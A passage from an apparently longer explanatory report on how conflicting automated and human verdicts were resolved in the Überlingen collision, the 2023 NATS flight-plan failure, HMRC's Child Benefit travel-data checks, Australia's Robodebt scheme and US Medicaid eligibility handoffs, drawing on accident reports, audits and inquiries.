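| 21:34:42 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | The pilot in command orders a descent before the message ends | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the instruction | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the descent begins | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain complies |
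| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | The crew acknowledges it and keeps descending | Keeps descending |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:12 | Reports traffic to the Tupolev's right, although the Boeing is on its left | The pilot in command searches the wrong part of the sky | |
| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's call while the Airbus is calling | | Reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
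| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

Three seconds after the climb advisory, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command, an instructor, replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, asked whether they should descend. The controller's second instruction cut the discussion short.

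The two TCAS units at Überlingen issued compatible verdicts. The conflict was between one of those verdicts and a person's instruction, so this was not a case of two automated checks contradicting each other. The Tupolev's crew still faced the same problem of choosing between two sources without a clear rule.

The controller's instruction or the TCAS advisories alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concludes that the instruction, though late, would still have worked if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level. In a statement published with the report's appendices (beginning with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*), Switzerland cites a simulation showing that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS advisories accurately. The danger arose because one crew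 followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

The controller could not see this happening because no automatic link sent TCAS advisories to the ground. When the advisory came, the Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory. The radio frequency was then busy, and the crew reported the advisory 23 seconds after it came, with both pilots speaking at once. The radar screen first showed the Boeing's descent at 21:35:24, eight seconds before impact.

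TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew went the wrong way, but only under conditions that kept it from reversing too often. One was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev never met that condition because they were descending at almost the same height. Each unit instead repeated its original advice more strongly, even though one crew was doing the opposite.

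### Rules that could be read both ways

Several of the manuals and international rules available to the Tupolev's crew supported both choices. The most important international rules came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation.

| Document | Reasons to follow TCAS | Reasons to follow the controller or the pilot's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
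| Tupolev operations manual | Prohibits manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory | Ranks air traffic control and visual lookout above TCAS, and lists the response to "climb" as a recommendation |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Tells pilots not to delay or modify their response | Describes TCAS as a backup to air traffic control |
| ICAO procedures for pilots | Allow for deviations from a controller's instruction after an advisory | Describe TCAS as an aid and leave pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict |
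| ICAO technical annex | Requires pilots to avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory | Contains mainly equipment specifications, so pilots could easily overlook the rule |

A pilot who had read the ban on opposite manoeuvres would climb, but one who remembered that air traffic control was the main protection against collisions, and TCAS only a backup, would keep descending. The word "backup" made this worse because it could mean either a system to use when the controller was unavailable or a last resort that should override a controller who had already failed.

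The Tupolev's manual gave the ground proximity warning system priority over TCAS when both gave advice at the same time. It had no equally direct rule for a conflict between an automated system and a controller.

Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had already published a leaflet in 1998 saying that pilots who received conflicting instructions should follow TCAS. It had no legal force for either operator because neither came from a member state.

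ICAO also barred controllers from changing an aircraft's path after its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre. This rule relied on a radio report that the Zurich controller never took in, and it did not cover the instruction he had given before the advisory. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

Training did little to resolve the ambiguity. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, while the Tupolev's crew had taken a course and an exam but had no suitable simulator. According to their airline, none of its pilots had ever dealt with a TCAS event in flight. The BFU suggests the pilot in command may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction.

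### TCAS precedence and how pilots respond

The same conflict had nearly caused a larger disaster 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan saw that two Japan Airlines jets were converging and meant to tell one of them, a DC-10, to descend, but mistakenly gave the flight number of the other, a Boeing 747. The 747 began to descend, and TCAS then instructed it to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

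The DC-10's crew followed TCAS, but the 747's captain followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. It was daylight, and the pilots saw each other in time. The 747 dived beneath the DC-10 and missed it by roughly 135 metres. The dive injured about 100 people, but all 677 on the two aircraft survived.

Japanese investigators published their findings in July 2002, less than two weeks after the Überlingen collision, and asked ICAO to make clear that TCAS takes precedence. The BFU made a similar recommendation that October. In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

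The new rule determines which verdict takes priority, but pilots still have to carry it out. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) reported how crews near Boston responded to climb advisories. Only 13% reacted as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

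Some of the pilots who went the opposite way had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe, so the 24% is not a rate of dangerous mistakes. The figures are also old and come from one region, but they cover ordinary flights, most of which no accident investigator would have examined. American guidance already told pilots to follow TCAS, with exceptions for safety and for visual contact, so the figures suggest that a clear precedence rule does not guarantee compliance.

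### Who took the blame for Überlingen

Under German law, the sole purpose of the BFU's investigation was to prevent future accidents, so its report names causes without assigning blame. It lists the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS advisory as the immediate causes. It also lists two underlying causes. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, had for years tolerated a single controller working at night.

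Three of the countries involved asked the BFU to publish their disagreements in the appendices. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, wanted more emphasis on Skyguide's management. Russia, the Tupolev's home country, stressed the controller's errors and said that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision because they had heard the instructions to the Tupolev. Switzerland, which was responsible for the controllers, wanted to add a third immediate cause, the Tupolev's descent below its assigned height.

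The recordings support these objections only in part. Russia argued that the Tupolev could not follow the climb advisory because it had already descended to 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above it. Both conditions held at about 21:35:15. But when TCAS first issued the advisory, 19 seconds earlier, the Tupolev was still at about 36,000 feet and the controller had not yet given the other aircraft's height.

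Switzerland was right that the Tupolev went below 35,000 feet, but the collision happened only 110 feet lower. If the Tupolev had levelled off at 35,000 feet as instructed and the Boeing had flown the same path, the two aircraft would still have passed dangerously close.

Chris Johnson examined the organisational causes further in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates European air traffic. The review found that the German investigators had paid little attention to how Skyguide should have assessed the risks before starting upgrade work that removed several of the controller's safeguards at once. It also found that the Swiss organisations had missed opportunities to learn from two earlier near misses.

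The BFU describes an earlier incident, in May 2001, in which the same controller misjudged the distance needed between two aircraft while working without a second controller. Skyguide held a 30-minute debriefing, kept no record of what people said, and added a distance scale to its radar screens. Investigators treated the incident as an isolated error, and single-controller night shifts continued.

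In February 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev killed the controller. In September 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted were managers, who received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth was fined. The criminal case therefore extended beyond the person nearest the accident, contrary to what the idea of a moral crumple zone would suggest, although the controller was no longer alive to stand trial.

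### One flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris

In the British case, the computers involved had time to stop, and nobody was in immediate danger. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed, follows the plan through each system.

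A flight plan lists the waypoints, or named positions, along a route. The airline had filed this one correctly, in ICAO's format. Eurocontrol's software accepted it, converted it to a European format and added waypoints. It then sent the expanded version to the countries that needed it, as it does with every such plan.

NATS's software had to find the part of the route that crossed British airspace. It worked through the plan as follows:

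1. It identified a waypoint called APSOV as the entry point.
2. It looked in the expanded plan for an exit point and found SITET. Eurocontrol had added SITET, so the software did not find it in the airline's original list and rejected it.
3. It tried ETRAT next and rejected it for the same reason.
4. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. DVL did appear in the original list, so the software accepted it.
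5. In the original list, however, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft now appeared to leave British airspace before entering it.

Eurocontrol had accepted the flight plan as valid, but NATS's software treated it as impossible. The software had confused two waypoints with the same code. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide are thought to share a code with another.

NATS had foreseen the general problem of duplicate codes and told its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, to allow for it. The supplier's programmers missed part of the required logic. NATS said the exact combination of waypoints and routes had not come up in more than 15 million earlier flight plans.

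The 2018 version of the software contained a separate test that would have detected the nonsensical result and sent the plan to a member of staff. Frequentis Comsoft left the test out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021. NATS did not learn that the test had existed until it ran further trials in June 2024, after the panel had finished its main report.

The regulator had not audited the 2021 change because it thought a significant safety risk was unlikely. That judgement was correct in a narrow sense, since the failure caused no reported safety incidents. But the regulator gave less weight to the possibility that a failure could ground hundreds of thousands of people without endangering them.

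### Why the identical backup failed

The main system disconnected itself when it encountered the impossible route, as its designers intended. A controller who saw a false route might make a dangerous decision, so by default the system stopped all automatic processing until an engineer could investigate.

A backup system took over immediately. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It received the same plan, reached the same result and disconnected too. The two shutdowns took about 20 seconds in all.

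The backup protected against hardware faults, which would rarely stop both machines at once. But a flight plan that always stops one machine will also stop an identical one, so the backup did not protect against that kind of fault. Similarly, a second check adds nothing if it always errs when the first does.

NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the CAA's panel that they had designed the backup mainly for hardware and connection failures, and that writing and testing different software for it would be expensive. NATS uses different software in some of its most critical systems, such as radio and radar, but neither company knew of an air traffic provider that did so for flight plans.

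Running two different programs would have made a simultaneous failure less likely, but one could have accepted a flight plan that the other rejected. NATS would then have needed a rule or a person to decide between them.

Setting the problem plan aside would have been less disruptive. NATS objected that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and that dropping a message could corrupt later updates to the same flight. But once both the main system and the backup had stopped on the same message, that message was obviously a likely cause. The panel concluded that the design should have isolated the plan, and Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the backup should not have received data that had already stopped the main system.

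### Finding someone who could diagnose the fault

After the shutdown, staff had to enter flight plans by hand. They could manage about 60 an hour, while the automatic system typically handled about 800 in busy periods. Controllers could keep working because their system held data for the next four hours, but this data went out of date as flights changed. NATS therefore limited the number of aircraft that could enter British airspace.

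Restarting the software did not help. The system that delivered messages removed a plan from its queue only after receiving confirmation that the processor had finished with it, so the problem plan stayed at the front. Both systems were working as specified, so every time engineers reconnected them, the same plan went through and stopped the processor again.

NATS had four levels of technical support and went through them in order.

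| Time | Who became involved | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| From 08:32 | Level 1 engineer on site | General knowledge of 50 to 60 systems |
| 09:06 | Level 2 engineer at home | Could not fully restart the system remotely |
| 11:47 | The same engineer, now on site | A full restart did not remove the message |
| 11:53 | Level 3 design expert | Did not recognise the error message |
| 12:39 | Frequentis Comsoft, the manufacturer | Had the necessary knowledge, but joined over four hours into the failure |

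Frequentis Comsoft estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of NATS contacting it. Its engineers understood the connection between the message queue and the processor, while NATS's experts knew each system separately. Frequentis Comsoft told NATS to move the problem plan out of the active queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last flight restrictions at 18:03.

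The delay had several causes. The Level 2 engineer was on call at home because of the public holiday and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. No single person was accountable for managing the incident, and NATS had no clear documentation of how its systems were connected. In its own report, NATS said it was "effectively impossible" to keep a complete map of its systems up to date. NATS classed this as a minor finding, but the CAA's panel thought it was major.

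The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 of them, and about 95,000 others waited more than three hours. The panel put airlines' costs at about £65 million and the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, though it could not measure passengers' losses accurately.

With about 200 extra staff, NATS could enter flight plans by hand at 80% of the automatic rate during the busiest seven months, at an estimated cost of £10.75 million a year. The losses from one failure on the scale of 2023 would equal roughly seven to nine years of that cost. Whether this would be good value depends on how often such failures occur and how much of the loss the extra staff would prevent. The panel accepted NATS's argument that a full manual backup would cost too much and introduce more errors.

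### Conflicts that a rule can and cannot settle

The conflict at Überlingen was foreseeable because TCAS and controllers could both tell a crew to change height, and sooner or later they would disagree. The crew had 36 seconds between the climb advisory and the collision, so they had no time to consult an arbiter. The BFU argues that checking with the controller after an advisory would defeat the purpose of TCAS.

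A precedence rule works well in that situation because it lets each crew predict what the other will do. At Überlingen, a rule that crews always follow the controller might also have prevented the collision, since the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. TCAS is usually the better choice because it has more recent information and coordinates both aircraft. The controller may not have noticed the danger or may have misidentified an aircraft, as in Japan.

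NATS's software already had something like a precedence rule. When it checked possible exit points, it gave the airline's original list priority over Eurocontrol's additions, and so correctly rejected SITET and ETRAT. The rule failed with DVL because the two lists appeared to agree. A stricter ranking of the sources would not have helped, because the software needed to detect that one code referred to two places.

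Nobody can write a precedence rule for every mismatch of this kind, so a chain of automated systems also needs a way to hold one doubtful case without stopping the rest, and someone who understands the connections between them well enough to resolve it. Under the 2018 software, staff would have handled the Los Angeles plan by hand.

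## Audits and inquiries into benefit payments

Auditors and public inquiries examine whole programmes, not single events as air accident investigators do, so they can count how many people a wrong verdict affected. Three benefit programmes, in Britain, Australia and the United States, each relied on two sets of records that could conflict about the same person. Officials did not have to act within seconds, as the pilots at Überlingen did, and could often have checked further before acting. In Britain and Australia, they left much of that checking to the claimant.

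### A parent in two sets of records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026-27 the benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but HMRC does not regularly ask them to confirm that they still do. It can approve a claim for a newborn and have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16. Some families move abroad without telling HMRC, and the payments continue.

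HMRC decided to look for these families in the Home Office's travel data. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits the British government's spending, describes what followed. Airlines send the Home Office their passengers' details before departure, so the data show who intended to travel, including people who then cancelled. The Home Office compared the data with Child Benefit records and gave HMRC the names of claimants who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It warned HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

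HMRC already had a second source, the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records of wages and the tax on them. A parent who still had a British job had probably not emigrated. These records don't cover self-employed people, and they can mislead when someone draws a pension or works for an international company, so the staff who checked them had to use judgement.

In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and received 4,262 matches. Experienced staff checked the payroll records first and dropped 527 people, about 12% of the matches. Other checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed 79 more. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

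The order of these steps determined which records took precedence. If the travel data suggested that a parent had left Britain but the payroll records clearly showed the parent working there, the payroll records were used, and the parent kept the money and never heard about the conflict.

### Moving the payroll check to the end

For the full rollout in 2025, HMRC had planned to use staff with experience of checking tax credits, another benefit. These staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff, who it thought could not handle the payroll check. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process. They also agreed a longer letter for claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU countries plus three others.

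A third change, which was accidental, was that the Home Office's matches covered possible absences over the previous five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun.

HMRC still suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, but it no longer looked at the payroll records first. By October 2025 it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, many of whom had never moved abroad.

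Residents of Northern Ireland were especially likely to face a false match. Suppose a mother flew from Belfast to Spain, then flew back to Dublin and drove home. British and Irish citizens can move freely between the UK and Ireland, and the Home Office's data had known gaps on these routes. The data would show her outward flight but no return, as though she had stayed in Spain. About 800 of the suspended claimants lived in Northern Ireland.

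Other parents had flown out and come back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, routes the rollout's data did not cover. Some had cancelled their trips. The Home Office had attached some travel records to the wrong person, and some claims were for children born after the supposed absence. HMRC could have caught many of these mistakes with the payroll check.

The National Audit Office compared the results of the pilot and the first rollout, using HMRC's figures from April 2026.

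| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The payroll check's share of the pilot is 13% here rather than 12% because the comparison leaves out the 79 cases that other checks removed.

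Of the people whose payments HMRC suspended in the first rollout, it later found 14,156 (59%) eligible or cleared them because of their payroll records. The National Audit Office's press release gave a figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants, which seems to leave out the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check. A job record doesn't prove eligibility, but the larger figure is a better estimate of how many people lost payments they probably should have kept.

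Moving the payroll check does not explain all of these suspensions. If HMRC had removed the same 5,327 people at the start, about 48% of the remaining claimants would still have turned out to be eligible, compared with 39% of those it suspended in the pilot. The longer travel period probably contributed. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm eligibility by telephone without documents, and the auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof.

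Neither set of verdicts is therefore fully reliable. Some people HMRC accepted by telephone may not have been entitled to the money. Some of those who never replied and lost their payments may have been eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up.

### The claimant as unpaid arbiter

To get the money back, a parent had to show which record was wrong. HMRC asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor, all within a month. A parent who had cancelled a trip had no return ticket to send. But HMRC could look up a parent's wages in its own system.

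The letter for EEA travellers was 14 pages long and had over 70 questions, including 27 about the claimant's partner. Other travellers received a six-page letter. HMRC had not tested the longer letter or asked its customer service specialists to help write it. HMRC believes most of the claimants received the longer letter, but could not tell the auditors how many.

These parents did an arbiter's work without pay. They had to find out why two government databases disagreed and collect the evidence, but HMRC had the authority to decide whether it was good enough. A parent who lost could ask for a reconsideration and then appeal, which meant more unpaid work.

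A family with two children loses £44.95 a week during a suspension, or about £360 over eight weeks. HMRC backdated the payments it reinstated, but that didn't help with bills due in the meantime. HMRC had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so about one eligible family in 14 was still waiting at the start of the new year. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long the average family waited.

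HMRC realised in mid-October that it needed to act, after a rise in calls from claimants and complaints from members of Parliament. It nevertheless opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and stopped opening them only at the end of the month. By February 2026 it had handled over 22,500 calls about the first rollout.

### Why nobody questioned the change

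HMRC's internal auditors found in December 2025 that the programme had no Senior Responsible Owner, the official normally accountable for the result of a British government project. No committee was responsible for approving the move from the pilot to the full rollout. Staff at the May workshop felt they had the authority to move the payroll check, and HMRC did not formally assess the risks of doing so.

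A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its main concerns were legality, privacy and security. HMRC saw the payroll check as an internal matter and did not mention the change before the board's final approval in July 2025. The board later told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout. It now asks public bodies each year to declare any changes.

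The Home Office had warned that its data was weak, and HMRC's experienced staff had a way to deal with it. When the staffing changed, no single person was responsible for asking what would happen to families whose travel and payroll records conflicted.

HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making to suspend payments, because staff made each decision using guidance. By that account, the case differs from one in which a bank's software blocks a payment by itself. But staff who see only a travel match have little reason to doubt it, so their involvement gives limited protection if evidence against the match arrives only after the decision.

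### HMRC's defence and the second rollout

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. It used the pilot's results to forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The forecast return includes some smaller compliance projects, and HMRC has not yet updated it to include the cost of correcting the first rollout. Even a much lower return could exceed the minimum of £3 for every £1 that the British government usually expects from such work.

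HMRC also corrected the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. It brought back a simpler payroll check, set up a dedicated team to answer calls, apologised and gave claimants another four weeks to reply. By mid-November it had automatically reinstated the 5,327 payments that the payroll check cleared.

Its argument about the overall burden is also somewhat persuasive. It had considered making every claimant reconfirm their eligibility periodically instead, which would bother nearly seven million families. HMRC expected the new checks to find about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. A well-targeted check would involve far fewer people, and the pilot suggested that this was possible.

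HMRC's compensation figures are less convincing evidence that the harm was small. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, about £63 each. It compensated one in every 278 people whom it suspended and later cleared. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to qualify, and many parents may have decided that more paperwork wasn't worth the trouble.

HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 with a different process.

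| Step | First rollout | Second rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Payroll check | After suspension | Before HMRC contacts the claimant |
| Payment | Stops when the enquiry opens | Continues for at least a month while the claimant replies |
| Proof of residence | Four kinds of evidence | Two kinds, which claimants can send online from April |
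| Claimants in Northern Ireland | Included | Excluded if they travelled to Ireland |
| New enquiries | Up to 5,240 a week | 50 a week, rising to 100 in late April |

HMRC at first excluded all claimants in Northern Ireland from the checks, but later included those who had travelled to countries other than Ireland, after finding that their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's. It also now removes claims for children who had not been born at the time of the absence. A working group led by a director oversees the checks.

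Continuing to pay while an enquiry is open lets families keep their benefit by default, at little cost. The first rollout saved about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 claims HMRC estimated were ineligible. An extra month of benefit for a family with two children costs about £195, or 3% of that. Suspending payments immediately therefore added little to the savings but cut off thousands of eligible families.

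The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying new uses of data but manage the risks better. The pilot supports this conclusion, although the savings are estimates that the auditors did not check independently. HMRC had a reasonably accurate process in 2024 and made it worse when expanding it.

### Robodebt and the averaged year

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, both sets of records could be correct and still produce a false debt. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method:

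1. Take the person's employment income for the whole year from the tax office.
2. Divide it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights.
3. Compare each result with the income that the person had reported for that fortnight.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to show that they did not under-report.
5. If they cannot, demand repayment.

Suppose a fruit packer earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job and claimed benefits for the next 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The tax office also had the correct total. But averaging spread that total evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the department's system would find A$13,000 of apparently unreported income for the months when the packer earned nothing.

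Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, which an annual total cannot show. The department nevertheless used annual totals to correct fortnightly records. HMRC's pilot and Robodebt both had a clear rule for which record took precedence, but the Australian department gave priority to the less informative one.

Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University warned about income averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

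Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked at a person's file, contacted the person and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, according to the Self-Employed Australia website, the department treated the tax figure as its primary source. It could raise a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed the income, and could add a 10% penalty.

Recipients had to find payslips and bank statements that were often several years old, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department had the power to demand the same documents itself. Because the scheme went back to the 2010-11 financial year, the fruit packer might have needed payslips from a farm that had since closed. If the packer couldn't find them, the averaged figure would stand.

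### Who knew and who answered

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme started and why it lasted so long. It found that officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

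By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The inquiry was a chance to stop the scheme, but the Royal Commission found that officials gave the Ombudsman a false explanation of the 2014 advice and withheld the instructions the lawyers had based it on. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law.

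The Ombudsman had the authority to investigate but did not have the full file. Its verdict probably did more harm than no verdict would have, because the department could point to it. The scheme continued for another two and a half years. It ended soon after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

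The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials from Social Services during work on the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The commission found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They included Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in early 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had earlier criticised him and, according to the Goulburn Post, rejected as "untrue" his evidence that he was told averaging was an established practice. The two findings are compatible, because a witness can give untrue evidence about a decision without having acted corruptly when making it.

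The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Its findings rested on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than criminal courts use, and prosecutors could not legally use key admissions from its investigation.

In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government said that ministers in the previous government bore ultimate responsibility. The Commission had also identified failures among public servants and in the bodies that should have stopped the scheme. This is the problem of many hands that Thompson described, although the inquiry traced several of the contributions in detail.

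The government bore most of the financial consequences. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that about 381,000 people had paid roughly A$751 million towards Robodebt demands, and that the government had promised to withdraw about A$1.76 billion of debts. The court also approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, which reached claimants in 2022.

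New evidence from the Royal Commission led the claimants' lawyers to appeal against that settlement in September 2024. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The summary keywords in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) include "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence".

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. An equal split of the settlement would give each registered person A$3,800. Only about a third as many people registered as had paid, though the two groups may not match exactly. As with HMRC's compensation, people had to come forward to receive anything.

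In September, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that claimants should receive their compensation before the end of 2026 and described a plan to exempt it from tax and from the income tests for other benefits. Parliament passed a bill on the payouts that month, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the company that financed the class action has gone to the appeals court over its own payout.

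Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal with the gaps between organisations. It asked the tax office and the benefits agency to review their joint data-matching and document every step. It called for a legal duty on department heads to help the Ombudsman, and for a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended publishing significant first-level tribunal rulings on benefits, which would help people learn from the successful challenges of others with the same problem.

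### Medicaid and the federal marketplace

American health coverage has a formal procedure for a similar conflict. Medicaid covers people with low incomes, and each state runs its own programme under federal rules. People who do not qualify can buy private insurance through a marketplace, often with a federal tax credit. Many states use the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. Anyone eligible for Medicaid cannot receive the credit, so somebody has to decide whether an applicant qualifies for Medicaid before the applicant can get the right help.

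When the federal marketplace finds an applicant eligible for Medicaid, the next step depends on which of two models the state has chosen.

| | Determination state | Assessment state |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the marketplace's finding | Final | Provisional |
| What the state agency does | Accepts the finding | Makes its own decision |
| If the state finds the applicant ineligible | Does not arise at this stage | The state's decision wins, and the file returns to the marketplace |

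The marketplace uses the same eligibility criteria under both models, so a state's choice changes who has the last word but not the test.

Dana Whitlock, an invented applicant, works at a garden centre, where her hours change every month. KFF's *Coordination between Medicaid and Marketplace Systems, January 2017* (2017) listed Wisconsin as an assessment state and Wyoming as a determination state. In Wisconsin then, the marketplace might have assessed Whitlock as eligible for Medicaid, and the state might then have used a newer payslip and found her income too high. In Wyoming, the marketplace's finding would have put her on Medicaid.

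After a refusal like Wisconsin's, federal guidance requires the state to send the file back to the marketplace. The marketplace must then accept the state's decision and check whether the applicant qualifies for a private plan and a tax credit, as explained in *In an assessment model, an applicant may be assessed eligible* (2020). Without that rule, the marketplace could repeat its first assessment and return Whitlock's file to the state, which could refuse again, and this could continue indefinitely. Even with the rule, Whitlock may have no insurance while the file is being transferred.

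The conflict can also come up at renewal. The state handles renewals once someone is on Medicaid, and if it finds the person ineligible, it sends the account to the marketplace, according to *In an assessment model, if an applicant applied via the Federally-Facilitated Marketplace* (2020).

A determination state remains partly accountable even though it no longer makes the decision. The federal regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires it to treat the case as if the person had applied to the state directly and to maintain oversight of its Medicaid programme.

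States can use both models at once. *Tech Tuesday* (2013), from the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, explained that Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which covers children in families with somewhat higher incomes, could each choose a model independently. The marketplace's decision could then be final for a mother applying to Medicaid but provisional for her son applying to CHIP.

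Federal guidance describes these transfers but does not give the number of applicants who go back and forth. KFF's table covers the 39 states that were using the federal marketplace's systems in January 2017 and shows whether each regularly had problems or delays in sending or receiving accounts. This is useful evidence that a precedence rule does not guarantee a smooth handoff. The table does not show how many people were affected, how long they waited or whether they ended up in the right programme, and it is nearly ten years old.

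Even a good count of returned applicants would not show which model is better. An assessment state reviews each case again, so it can find the marketplace's mistakes and send those applicants back. A determination state accepts the same mistakes and doesn't send the applicants back, so its lower count could mean either that the marketplace made fewer errors or that fewer were noticed.

States also chose their own model, so the two groups may differ in staffing, computer systems and the kinds of people who apply. A fair comparison would take similar applicants from both groups, have independent reviewers decide each case again, and measure errors and waiting times. Until then, the case for either model rests mainly on reasoning that determination should be faster when the marketplace is usually right, and that assessment should be safer when the state has better information.

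### From totals to individual cases

Britain's National Audit Office worked mainly from HMRC's documents and unaudited data, and published its findings within nine months of the problems appearing. It identified the change that caused the problems, counted the suspensions and established that no single official was responsible for the programme. It did not examine individual claims or test the quality of the Home Office's data.

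The Australian inquiries could use emails, legal advice and testimony to trace what named people did. The National Anti-Corruption Commission alone heard from more than 40 witnesses. These sources are much better evidence of who knew what, but the Royal Commission reported almost four years after the averaging had stopped, too late to prevent any false debts.

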